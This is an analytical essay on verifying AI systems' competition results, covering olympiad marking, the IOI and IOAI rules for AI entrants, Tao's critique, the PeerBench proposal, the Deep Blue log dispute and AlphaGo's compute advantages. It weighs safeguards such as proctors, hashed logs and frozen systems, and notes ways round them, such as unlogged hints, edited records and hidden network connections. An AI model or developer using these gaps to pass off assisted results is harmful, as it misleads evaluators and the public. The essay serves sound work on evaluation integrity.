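AlGhamdi's review of earlier research includes a study closer to mathematics, in which Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica compared GPT-5's marks with those of human teaching assistants on the written answers of 342 calculus students at ETH Zürich. The AI's marks accounted for about 85% of the variation in the assistants' marks. Keeping only the AI's high-confidence marks raised this to 95% but left about 70% of the items for people to grade.

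In another study in the review, Morjaria and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 mark 60 short answers by medical students. Without a question-specific marking scheme, its marks averaged 0.37 or 0.47 points higher than those of human markers on a five-point scale, depending on the instructions. The difference disappeared when it was given such a scheme.

This supports half of the case for official judges, because it suggests that even competent markers can make systematic errors without the scheme. But it also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the scheme itself. The IMO could publish the scheme after the closing ceremony, along with the captains' rulings on cases the scheme didn't cover. Outsiders could then mark AI proofs to nearly the same standard and check the official marks. The IMO's judges would still have the advantage of having seen all the students' scripts, but they would no longer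 be the only people able to give a comparable score.

### Programming contests

Programming contests avoid most arguments about marking because a computer marks the answers. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, the organisers' computer runs each submitted program on hidden test inputs, checks the outputs, and rejects programs that take too long or use too much memory. An ICPC team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test, while the IOI also gives partial points for passing some groups of tests. The computer applies the same tests whoever wrote the program, so style can't influence the result.

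A pass is weaker evidence than a valid proof, because an incorrect program can pass if the organisers didn't think of the input that breaks it. Automatic judging also lets contestants learn that a program has failed and try again. If each of a system's programs has an independent 5% chance of being correct, the system has a 92% chance of solving the problem within fifty submissions, so the limit on submissions is as important as the time limit.

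Three AI companies took part alongside the 2025 IOI in Sucre, Bolivia, one on site and two remotely. The minutes of the IOI (2025) set out what each could claim. The on-site company could say that IOI staff had verified "no meaningful human interaction" and that it had followed the same time and submission limits as the students. The remote companies could also say they had followed those limits, but had to add that nobody had verified or supervised their entries for human interaction. The IOI described their participation as running on an "honour system".

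All three companies needed the IOI's approval to publish their results and had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony began. They could not mention one another. The IOI also asked them to disclose all human interaction in as much detail as possible, so that it could design better rules for future contests.

Two companies with the same score would thus have had to describe it differently, depending on what the staff had been able to see. The IMO's coordinators did not make this distinction in 2025, although Dolinar's warning implied that every AI entry there counted as unsupervised.

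The IOI's arrangements were much less orderly than its wording suggested. The invitations had come out of sponsorship discussions, and its governing committee had not been involved. When the committee first discussed them at the contest, the companies had signed no agreements, and only the company on site had a protocol. One committee member cited the backlash against AI companies at the IMO as a warning. The committee later planned to apologise to the national delegations for the lack of transparency and to tell them that the companies were paying to take part, but not how much. Its treasurer described the sums as substantial. Money is unlikely to change an automatic judge's verdict, but it could affect how strictly staff interpret a phrase such as "meaningful human interaction". A contest that vouches for a sponsor's run should therefore at least publish the supervisors' notes.

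### Whose score is it?

An official olympiad mark applies to a set of written answers. Dolinar was careful about this in a 2026 message to Huawei, quoted by 中华网, which congratulated the company because "the solutions from HUAWEI" had earned 42 points. In its headline, 中华网 credited the achievement to Huawei's Xiaoyi agent. Xiaoyi, or Celia in English, is also Huawei's name for its AI assistant, so a customer might reasonably assume that the assistant on her phone had won the medal.

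钟 describes the entry as an agent system that Huawei had optimised for competitions, not a general-purpose model. It could use outside tools for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures. The IMO allows students only writing and drawing instruments, not calculators or computers. The score of 42 is comparable with a student's as a judgement of the proofs, but the system produced them with tools that students are not allowed to use.

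RedNote's entry also included more than the named model. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), the company's developers built an internal harness around a branch of that model, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote had promised to release its model openly, but someone who downloads the model alone doesn't get the system that earned the score. Changing only the scaffolding can change the medal, as it did when GLM 5.2 moved from bronze to gold in the 2026 paper's reruns.

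A coordinator can't discover any of this from a finished proof, so only a proctor or reliable logs could tie the mark to a particular system.

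## The view that outsiders should fix the test conditions in advance

Markers can't tell from a finished proof what conditions the AI ran under, so some critics of the 2025 results wanted someone other than the developers to set those conditions and publish them before the contest. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, asked for a controlled test with conditions "dictated by an arbiter outside of these AI companies".

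### Tao's argument

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a former IMO gold medallist, argued for this view on Mastodon just after the 2025 olympiad. He objected to treating AI capability as "a singular quantity", as if a task were either within reach of current tools or not. He wrote that what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results.

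Tao illustrated this with the students. Each country sends six, who work alone with pen and paper, and their team leader takes no part in the exam. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces the rest of the thread, in which Tao imagined a leader who changes the format. The leader might give the students several days for each question, or put them in an expensive machine that fits months of their time into the four and a half hours. He might rewrite the questions in a form they find easier, or let them use computer algebra, textbooks and the internet. He might have all six work on one problem together, or steer them away from approaches he knows will fail. He might collect six answers to each question and hand in only the best. If none was good enough, he might withdraw the team without anyone learning that it had entered.

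The students would still have written every answer themselves. But Tao argued that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these formats. He warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, without "a controlled test methodology that was not self-selected by the competing teams". He also said he would not comment on self-reported competition results unless the developer had disclosed its method before the contest. He later added that he had no single result in mind.

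Tao wants developers to disclose their test conditions in advance and to work under the same conditions as everyone else, and a developer can meet one demand without the other. Suppose a laboratory tries the olympiad with a single model, with a team of cooperating models, and with a model that can search a library of old solutions. Only the team reaches gold, and the laboratory then publishes an accurate description of the team. Readers know the conditions but not that two other set-ups failed. Disclosure in advance would prevent this. If the laboratory instead announces in June that its model will have three days and a library, it has met the first demand, but its gold medal still isn't comparable with a student's or a rival's. A fair comparison requires everyone to work under the same conditions, and somebody has to choose them.

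The second round of First Proof, a test built from mathematicians' own research questions, shows how much the set-up can matter. Nature reported that a team from ETH Zürich did best, solving six of the ten problems with a system in which an "advisory council" of all three major chatbots vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers. A UCLA team that had built its own scaffolding around ChatGPT came second, ahead of OpenAI, which entered ChatGPT without scaffolding. A Princeton team that used scaffolding mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, so scaffolding alone did not guarantee a good result. Three entries used ChatGPT and got different results, so a reader who knew only the chatbot's name could not tell which result was meant. With only ten problems, though, some of the differences could be luck.

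Developers seldom volunteer the details needed for such comparisons. Reuel and colleagues examined results that both a developer and an outside party had reported. They found that the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the results, and the developers had filled in none.

Mowshowitz thought Tao's objections were valid but mattered mainly for comparing models of similar ability. He argued that almost every high-school student would still score zero even with all of Tao's changes except proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints. He also thought it fair for a company to run many copies of a model at once, since it can do the same in real use.

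This reply depends on the models having had no outside tools or internet access. Mowshowitz treated that as confirmed, although he noted that the public was taking OpenAI's word on many details. The reply has also become less useful as AI scores have risen. Several systems scored 42 in 2026, so readers now mostly want to know which system is better, cheaper or more reliable, and Mowshowitz agrees that the conditions matter for such comparisons. Tao seems to have moved in the same direction. According to Data Party THU's *AI's Shift from Gold Medals to Cost‑Effective Quantitative Success*, he later called for transparent reporting of costs and success rates now that AI had passed such headline milestones.

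### A proctored exam for AI models

Wohnig and colleagues want AI testing to work more like the SAT or a bar exam. Organisers would keep the questions secret until the run, by writing new ones or drawing on an encrypted reserve. After each round, they would publish a fixed share of the questions and never use them for scoring again. Question writers would post hashes beforehand so that other members of the network could check a random sample against the originals. A developer caught using leaked questions would be excluded.

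Under this view, the fairest score depends on when the test is written and when the models take it. Question writers should finish the test before developers release the models, because a writer who knows how the models behave can choose questions that favour one of them. If models A and B each solve half of a large collection, and the writer keeps only questions that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. All the models should also take the test at the same time, and nobody should reuse the questions. Otherwise, a company that enters one model in March could train its next model on the questions before entering it in June.

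These rules are hard to keep because writers would have to produce good new questions continually, and models from different sittings would be difficult to compare. Wohnig and colleagues therefore compromised in their prototype, PeerBench, which prioritizes scoring a model as soon as its developer asks. They plan to reserve some questions for simultaneous sittings. They acknowledge that a model's first score may be too high if the same company's earlier model has already seen the questions.

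The prototype also falls short of a proctored exam because it doesn't run the models in a sealed environment. Developers provide a connection through which question writers send questions to the model and receive its answers. Even with a perfect record of that exchange, a question writer can't tell whether a second model, a search engine or an employee contributed to an answer. Hash commitments don't help, because they fix only the questions that were asked.

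PeerBench relies on its members to keep the examiners honest. Reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and the test's weight in a model's score is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)),

where q is the average rating and ρ is the writer's reputation. A test rated 0 from a writer with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 0.6, almost as much as the 0.7 that a test rated 1 earns for a writer with no reputation. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews, so copying the majority is a safe way to do well. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change. In their full design, members also put down money that they lose if they misbehave.

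They suggest that the exam could be hosted by an existing neutral body, such as NIST or the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, or by a new non-profit. The exam board would draw its members from several institutions and rotate them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that leaked questions are the most important and difficult problem in testing generative AI, and that the organisers of AI competitions have already developed effective defences because they have had to deal with cheats.

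### The AI track at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which high-school students solve machine-learning problems. In August 2026, 473 students from 108 countries competed in Astana, Kazakhstan, according to TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That year IOAI also created a separate track for AI systems, with rules that address nearly everything on Tao's list.

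The track had two sessions, on 4 and 6 August. IOAI was to release three tasks at the start of each, as the students began their own round, and the AI systems had six hours to solve them. A system had to write code that trains a machine-learning model and submit that code to Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. Kaggle would run every entrant's code on the same type of hardware, with one graphics processor and a target of less than thirty minutes per submission.

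The AI systems ran elsewhere. IOAI's *AI Model Track* page says each organisation uses its own hardware, of any kind, and nobody needs to travel to Astana. IOAI could therefore observe compliance with some of its rules but needed the entrant's help with others. The table compares the rules with Tao's seven changes.

| Change to the format | IOAI's rule | What IOAI has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Six hours for three tasks, with no limit on hardware | Kaggle's clock for the deadline; the entrant's figures for computing |
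| Rewritten questions | IOAI supplies the tasks and a short starting prompt | The entrant's records of what the system received |
| Outside tools | Entrants declare internet access, search, code libraries and private tools | The entrant's declaration and records |
| Teamwork | Entrants declare the use of multiple agents | The entrant's declaration and records |
| Hints | A person may start the run but not correct or improve the answers | The entrant's records |
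| Submitting only the best answer | At most 50 submissions per task | Kaggle's count; the entrant's records for discarded drafts |
| Silent withdrawal | No withdrawal after taking part | IOAI's own leaderboard |

The rule on human help is stricter than anything the IMO is known to have enforced. The system has to submit its own work, and if it stops, an employee may enter only a "continuation" prompt that IOAI has written. But employees may watch its output and restart supporting services that fail. With nobody from IOAI present, an engineer who saw the system pursuing a bad idea could restart a healthy service, hoping for a better second attempt. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, by contrast, staff could watch the one company that competed on site.

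The limit of fifty submissions also restricts less than it seems. The system can check its scores as it goes, so it may get fifty rounds of feedback on each task. It can also write a thousand programs on the company's machines and send Kaggle only the most promising. Still, the limit is the same for everyone and public in advance, so readers know how many official attempts a score may have taken.

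IOAI expects entrants to publish the time taken, the cost in dollars and the total input and output tokens, and says these figures will help separate systems with equal scores. That gives entrants a reason to report low numbers. The jury could check the stated cost of a public model against its token count and advertised price, but it could not do this for an internal model.

### What IOAI's jury verifies

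Most of the checking takes place after the contest. Entrants learn their percentile on each task within 24 hours of a session. After the second session, they have 48 hours to decide whether to seek verification under their own name or appear under a pseudonym. Those who use a pseudonym are ineligible for a medal. A company that does badly can hide its identity, but readers can still see its result on the leaderboard.

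Entrants who choose verification have a few weeks to hand over confidential records of both sessions. These should include timestamped inputs and outputs, every use of a tool, the work of any subordinate agents and all human-written system prompts. Such records would be far more informative than a finished answer, but they come from the company under examination, which could edit them before handing them over. IOAI could detect later edits by requiring each entrant to post a hash of its records as soon as a session ends. A company that wanted to cheat could still leave an employee's hint out of the original log, and only a proctor or a machine outside the company's control would stop that.

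The rules reserve medals for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and other publicly accessible models, so that the jury can reproduce the results independently. An internal model gets a percentile for reference but no medal. This is the strongest rule in the design, because a rerun doesn't require trust in the company's records. However, IOAI defines an entry as a whole system, including its scaffolding, which remains the company's property, so access to the public model alone may not be enough for a rerun. The rules also don't define how closely a second run must match the first.

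Readers would learn less about a system's ability from an IOAI medal than from an IMO score. IOAI measures each system against the best AI result on each task and releases only percentiles. If six systems enter, the winner might have solved every task, or it might have done poorly but better than the other five. IOAI reserves any comparison with the students for itself, which stops companies from announcing on their own that they beat them. It also promised to publish the tasks within six weeks so that outsiders could test public models and see how hard the tasks were.

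Companies have some influence over the process. Each entrant may nominate one member of the track's jury, subject to approval, but IOAI's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions. Sponsors may enter two models for free, and other entrants may enter one. A further model costs €25,000. Unlike the informatics olympiad in 2025, IOAI published its prices and its sponsors' privileges beforehand. It also states that a place in the ranking does not certify the model.

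While registration was still open, IOAI said that "several major AI labs" had expressed interest, without naming them. Its track page lists no entrants or verified results, although the rules scheduled the awards and final report for about six weeks after the contest. The rules are a useful model for other organisers, but it isn't yet clear whether leading companies will submit to them or whether a jury can catch a false declaration.

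### Where agreement ends

Many people who work on AI evaluation already accept much of this in principle. In a June 2026 Delphi survey, 121 participants answered the same questions over several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices, but the groups taking part split over checks that outsiders could verify before the run.

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a network of government evaluators has agreed on a weaker requirement, which is that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. An evaluator could meet this requirement with a private memo. If it had to file the memo with someone else, it could no longer change the plan quietly, which is probably one reason for resistance to outside checks.

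Another reason is paperwork. Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a run to separate pre-registration systems because they worried that evaluators wouldn't use their reporting form at all if it included fields for which no published record exists.

### Objections to conditions set by outsiders

Outside testing is expensive. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions a year and estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 9-fold to 900-fold each year. At those rates, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,100 to $111,000 in a year. Waiting would save the examiners a lot of money, but by then many people could use the capability.

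Wohnig and colleagues would cover the costs with modest entry fees and public money for academic teams. IOAI avoids most of these costs by having entrants pay for their own computing, but this means the jury doesn't control the machines. That may be a sensible trade-off for an ordinary olympiad result, because others can repeat the test later on a public model at low cost.

Delay is a harder problem, because a company that ignores the organisers can announce first. Mowshowitz quotes Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, as saying that the companies cooperating with the IMO in 2025 had agreed on 16 July to wait until at least 28 July. OpenAI, which was not part of the agreement, announced on 19 July. Google DeepMind got permission to publish two days later, but Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI had taken much of the attention by then. Even if organisers shorten the wait, companies that don't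 agree to it will still have an advantage. Journalists and readers could reduce that advantage by treating an early, unsupervised score as provisional, as Tao in effect did when he declined to comment on such results.

Wohnig and colleagues would keep old questions open for practice and use secret ones only for certified scores, because developers need public questions to find out why a model fails, and competition for places on public leaderboards sometimes produces real advances. To reassure people who suspect that the secret questions favour one method, the exam board would publish statistics on topics and difficulty with each test, and release the questions after retiring them.

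IOAI's medal rule excludes the models that outsiders know least about. Under such a rule, OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model could have received a percentile but no medal. That seems right if a medal is meant to show that a jury has reproduced the result, but the rule doesn't help anyone who needs to know what unreleased models can do. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that developers could submit models in sealed software containers, which would let the host run them without exposing their weights. A company would have to trust the container to protect those weights, which are some of its most valuable property.

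Rules can also become outdated before the contest begins, as with the Lean contest that the IMO offered and OpenAI refused in 2025. An organiser that fixed its rules a year ahead might repeatedly test methods that developers had abandoned. IOAI scheduled its technical rules for 1 July, about five weeks before the first session, which left less time for them to go out of date. Its requirement to declare tools should also last longer than a list of banned tools, because it covers new kinds of tool that nobody at IOAI had thought of.

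## Whether a human helped during the run, and the Deep Blue logs

IOAI's rules let an employee start an AI system but not correct its work, and the jury would learn of a breach mainly from the company's own records. Chess players argued over the same problem in 1997, when world champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov suggested that a person had helped the computer, but IBM held nearly all the evidence.

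Kasparov won the first game on 3 May, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth on 11 May, so Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM therefore paid all the impartial officials. They did not question the officials' integrity, and noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he beat an earlier version of the machine.

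### The help that the rules allowed

IBM's team could change Deep Blue's program between games. After the 1996 match, team member Murray Campbell said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that they could "patch holes" but had chosen not to. The operators did answer draw offers during play in that match, because the machine never accepted one. They turned down Kasparov's offer in game 5 and lost. In 1997 the team did change the program between games, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, and IBM maintained that people had intervened only between games.

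Grandmasters had also trained the machine. Price (1998) reported in *Deep Blue* on a talk by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the computer's chess chips. Hsu said that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin would play until he fell behind, then take back some moves and try again until he found a weakness, which the engineers then removed. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu said that Benjamin had taught the team, for example, that a player should sometimes line up pieces on a closed file (a column of the board) and wait for the best moment to open it. The engineers gave the program a bonus for doing this, and it used the idea to keep Kasparov on the defensive in game 2. A spectator could therefore recognise a grandmaster's idea in the computer's play even if no grandmaster had touched the computer that day.

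### The moves that Kasparov doubted

Deep Blue played White in game 2. On move 36 it could have moved its queen to b6 and gone on to win two pawns. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4), which blocked the pawn advance Kasparov needed for a counterattack. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote that most computers went for the pawns without hesitation.

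Kasparov resigned nine moves later. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that week that he had given up a drawn position. He could have moved his queen to e3, let Deep Blue take a bishop, and then forced a draw by perpetual check. Kasparov could not understand how a machine that had found Be4 could also have allowed this. Chabris reported in *Brave New Chess World* that when someone asked Kasparov after game 3 whether he suspected human intervention, he recalled the goal that Diego Maradona scored illegally in 1986 and credited to "the hand of God".

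Schaeffer and Plaat found nothing odd in Deep Blue playing Be4 and later missing a draw. A chess computer searches ahead to a limited depth, and the consequences of Be4 lay within that depth while the drawing line ran slightly beyond it. Kasparov missed the draw as well. The mistake doesn't clear IBM, since a person could have helped at move 36 and stopped before the end, but it isn't evidence of cheating either.

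### What happened to the logs

On Saturday 10 May, after game 5, Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal the logs, the printed record of Deep Blue's search, so that he could examine them after the match. Chandrasekaran (1997), in *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, reported that IBM officials agreed that day to place a copy with a neutral party. On Sunday evening, after Deep Blue had won, the officials said they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. The team's leader, Chung-Jen Tan, said that the computer had received no human help during the games and that portions of the logs might eventually appear in scientific journals.

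Chabris wrote later that month that Kasparov's side had received the log of game 2 after the match, and that Kasparov's spokesman said the log lacked the information they needed. In an article for Time dated 26 May, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, Kasparov complained that he still didn't have the complete printouts. IBM eventually put the logs on its website, about three years after the match according to Mader (2006) in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*.

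A commenter on Silver's article, signing as Joel Benjamin, defended the delay. He wrote that IBM had given him copies in 1997 and had not thought publication important, "because nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists". He asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. But IBM had announced that a computer beat the world champion, which was true only if the computer had chosen its own moves.

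### What the logs could prove

Deep Blue's logs recorded only a small part of its search. The team told Scientific American in 1996 that the machine could search about 20 billion positions for one move, too many to record, so it printed only its principal line, the sequence of moves it currently rated best. According to Price, Hsu called the logs "somewhat basic" and said they could not capture what all the chess processors were doing.

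Even experts disagreed about how to read the Deep Blue logs. In the talk that Price attended, Hsu dismissed an interpretation by the programmer Amir Ban, apparently that Deep Blue had considered 36.axb5 for less than a second. Hsu said that the machine had been examining both the exchange and the queen move all along, but had ranked the queen move first until the last minute, when it rejected that move. He didn't know why it had done so. He could have found out only by using the terminal while the machine was thinking. The rules forbade that, which kept the engineers from helping the machine but also from collecting the best evidence that nobody had helped it.

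Suppose an operator had typed a command telling the program to ignore the queen move. The search would have continued and produced 36.axb5 as its own best choice. The printout would have shown the queen move in first place and then a sudden change, the same pattern Hsu described. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but a log of principal lines can't rule it out unless the log also records every command the operators entered.

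A log can distinguish some kinds of help from others. In game 6 Deep Blue sacrificed a knight and soon won. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's later view that the machine moved so quickly that someone must already have entered the move. Hsu recalled in 2005 that the team had examined the position about two months before the match and found that Deep Blue evaluated its own side as ahead. The rules allowed both prepared and calculated moves, but a complete log would show which this was, because a computer doesn't need to search for a move it can look up.

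All this assumes that the logs are genuine. IBM, the company suspected of cheating, held the only public version for about three years, and another reader of Silver's article objected that it could have added the right moves before printing. The neutral copy could have addressed most of this objection, but IBM agreed to lodge it six days after game 2, so it could have ruled out only changes made after it was lodged. Neither Chandrasekaran nor Chabris describes anyone comparing a sealed copy with the published one.

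### Whether other programs find the moves

Kasparov's suspicion began with his belief that no computer would play this way. Chess programs have since tested that belief.

| Year | Program | Length of search | Choice on move 36 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Fritz 9 | 21 hours, 75 billion positions | Queen to b6 | Mader |
| 2006 | Deep Shredder 9 | 47 hours, 66 billion positions | Queen to b6 | Mader |
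| 2008 | Toga | 4 minutes, 267 million positions | 36.axb5, then Be4 | Corbit, in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* |
| 2015 | Komodo 8 | 2 minutes, 686 million positions | 36.axb5, then Be4 | Silver |

Mader thought his results were odd, because he estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions in its nearly seven minutes on the move, fewer than either of his programs. But in his tests, Deep Shredder's evaluation of the queen move fell from a 1.39-pawn advantage for White after ten minutes to 0.52 after two days. Toga's evaluation fell from 1.88 to 0.71 within three minutes, and after 4 minutes and 18 seconds the program ranked the exchange first. Hsu had described the same late switch in Deep Blue ten years earlier.

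Silver adds that Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 also choose 36.axb5. His publisher, ChessBase, sells Komodo, but anyone can repeat the analysis. He also found that the queen move would have kept a strong advantage if Deep Blue had followed it with Be4, so the choice mattered less than Kasparov thought.

These results show that a machine could find the moves but, as a sceptic replied to Corbit, they don't prove that Deep Blue found them unaided. The most direct evidence comes from Chabris, a national master in chess. He wrote in *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002), a newspaper review published five years after the match, that he had been in Deep Blue's control room throughout and had seen no human intervention. He had reported in 1997 that the match's appeals committee also considered the allegations unfounded. Deep Blue very probably played its own moves, but IBM could have given the public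 much better reasons to believe it.

### The rematch

In his Time article, Kasparov challenged IBM to a match of ten games over twenty days under an independent organiser. He also asked that Deep Blue first play ten games against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present, and that he receive the logs. This would have given him games to study and some idea of how the machine behaved under observation. IBM declined, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

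Deep Blue stayed in operation for several years after the match, as Hsu recorded in his memoir, *Behind Deep Blue*. Many accounts wrongly say that IBM dismantled it straight away, and some people suspect that IBM did so to prevent further tests. Because the machine was still running, the absence of a public demonstration is harder to excuse. Unless IBM had removed the chess chips or lost the match program, it could have set up the position from game 2 and let outsiders watch the machine choose its move.

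Hsu later tried to arrange a match himself. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) summarises his open letter, which says that he had left IBM, spent "a small personal fortune" on the rights to the chess chip, and written to Kasparov's agent late in 1999. After a long exchange, the agent replied that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way". So both sides turned down a rematch at some point. Kasparov said in a podcast in December 2016 that research for a book had increased his respect for Deep Blue's team.

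### Five safeguards, from weakest to strongest

A declaration like Tan's is the weakest safeguard. It prevents misunderstandings if it is specific. Honest people may disagree about whether restarting a crashed program or choosing between two drafts counts as help, so a good declaration lists every human action between the first question and the last answer, and everyone who had access signs it. It can't rule out deliberate cheating, but a cheat would have to lie, and a colleague may later expose the lie.

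An observer beside the operators can rule out the crudest help, such as a grandmaster at the console or an engineer typing in a move, but can't see what travels through a network cable. The observer needs to understand the system well enough to tell a routine restart from a second attempt. She should also be independent of the developer and publish her notes promptly. Chabris's statement, for example, would have been more useful to Kasparov in May 1997 than it was in December 2002.

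Hash commitments during play stop anyone from rewriting the record afterwards. After each move, the computer would hash the new part of its log together with the previous hash:

hₖ = SHA-256(hₖ₋₁ followed by the log of move k).

The arbiter would have written down hₖ before Kasparov replied. Since each hash depends on all the earlier ones, changing the log of move 36 later would alter every hash from move 36 onwards. IBM would have had minutes, not three years, to invent a convincing log. The hashes would also have revealed nothing that Kasparov could use during the match. That matters because, as Price reports, the team refused any request, such as one for practice games, that would have made Kasparov a "laughingstock" if he had made it to a human challenger for the title. As with IOAI's records, though, hashes can't expose help that the operators never logged.

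A third party can rule out much more human help by running a frozen system. The developer hands over the program, its settings and any stored material before the contest, and the third party records their hashes, disconnects the machine from outside networks and operates it alone. The developer's staff then can't suggest a move, reject an answer or adjust the program after a bad game. In 1997, this would have required a different rule about changes between games and a third party willing to operate a 1.4-ton supercomputer. Running a frozen system still allows all the help people built in beforehand, including Benjamin's lessons.

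A rerun goes further because outsiders don't have to trust the original attempt. If the same frozen system does equally well under supervision on new tasks of the same difficulty, it evidently doesn't need help to perform at that level. A rerun can't show what happened the first time, and one failure proves little. Hsu told Scientific American that Deep Blue might behave differently from the same position, even with the same program and hardware, because its processors searched in parallel. If it chose 36.axb5 in 30% of attempts, a single rerun would miss the move 70% of the time, but ten reruns would all miss it only about 3% of the time. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of reruns before they start.

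### A model in the developer's own data centre

Kasparov complained that the playing site had been built around the machine, with its air conditioning and the dozens of people who supported it. An observer could at least stand near those people. Today's leading models usually run in distant data centres, so an observer sitting with the engineers sees only a screen. Like PeerBench's question writers, she can't tell whether an employee in another city or a second model contributed to the output.

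If the observer controls the only keyboard in the room, she can rule out help from the people beside her. She can also keep her own copy of everything she sends and receives, and hash it without relying on the developer. She can't do this for messages between computers inside the data centre. The developer can hash its internal logs as they grow, but those logs contain only what its own software records. The IMO's statement that it could not rule out human involvement would apply here too.

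A fast answer is some evidence that no human helped. If a model writes a ten-page proof in two minutes, no employee composed it during that time. But an employee needs only about five seconds to type "try induction on the number of points", and two olympiad sessions last nine hours in total. For shorter tasks, an organiser could send two hundred questions at once and require the answers within ten minutes. Ten hidden helpers would then have thirty seconds to read and answer each question. This doesn't work for problems that take the model hours, and it doesn't detect help from a second model, which can answer as quickly as the first.

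*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) proposes an extensive system of records for testing AI agents' skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent reads before a task. The registry, a directory that decides which skills to list, first records a skill's hash in a log that nobody can rewrite. The examiner then commits to the test rules and a secret number. The system generates the questions by combining that number with a public random value that did not exist when the examiner committed, so neither side can choose questions to suit the skill. The final certificate includes hashes of the transcripts, and anyone can recompute the verdict from the published material. If an examiner abandons a test, the commitment stays visible with no result.

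Even this method requires some trust. An examiner who secretly helps the skill's author can leak the number, so Chettupalli and Dingari suggest dividing it among several examiners or releasing it inside protected hardware. They also limit each certificate to the agent "as it was served during the exam", because an outsider can't inspect the model behind a commercial service. Hardware that signs a statement of the code it is running could partly address this, but only for the computers that have it, and a service may pass a question through many that don't.

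For a contest, the developer could load the frozen model onto a dedicated, isolated group of machines and let an outside auditor block staff logins and connections to the rest of the company. The auditor would have to understand the network well enough to notice a connection the developer had not mentioned. If the developer will not allow that much access, it can still keep the frozen model and let outsiders test it on new problems after the contest. An employee could secretly help with those problems too, but would have to do so in every new test.

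## Time, computing power and preparation, from AlphaGo to the olympiads

An AI system that follows the rules and gets no human help during play may still have far more time, computing power and practice than its opponent. Go players argued about this in 2016, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and the game had been much harder for computers than chess.

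### The closed match against Fan Hui

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in what Google's blog post *AlphaGo* describes as a "closed-doors match" at DeepMind's London office. The public learned of it on 27 January 2016, when Nature published *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016).

The paper describes the match conditions in unusual detail. Fan chose the time limits in advance, an impartial referee oversaw the match, and both sides agreed that only the five formal games would decide it. Each player had one hour per formal game, followed by three 30-second periods. Once the hour ran out, a player lost a period each time a move took longer than 30 seconds. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0. The two also played five informal games without the initial hour, so they had to move quickly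 from the start. Fan won two of these.

Fan scored better in the faster, informal games, but ten games are too few to show that AlphaGo played worse with less time. If the time limit made no difference and AlphaGo's two losses fell at random among the ten games, both would be in the informal games 22% of the time.

The effect of hardware is much clearer. AlphaGo uses neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge the resulting positions, and more processors let it examine more positions before it chooses a move. Silver and colleagues tested one version on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), and another spread over many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Both had about five seconds per move, and the larger version won 77% of its games against the smaller one.

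On the paper's rating scale, Fan was rated 2,908, the single-machine version of AlphaGo 2,890, and the distributed version, which he faced, 3,140. These ratings suggest that Fan and the single-machine version were evenly matched, but that the distributed version had a 79% chance of winning each game. The comparison is rough because the programs earned their ratings in much faster games than Fan's formal ones. Still, a reader who knew only the name AlphaGo and the time limits could not have told whether Fan faced an even opponent or a strong favourite.

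### The complaints about the match in Seoul

AlphaGo played Lee in public and won 4–1. The press release from Google DeepMind (2016) announced five games at a Seoul hotel between 9 and 15 March, with a million-dollar prize, a livestream and television coverage across Asia. Each player had two hours per game and then three 60-second periods.

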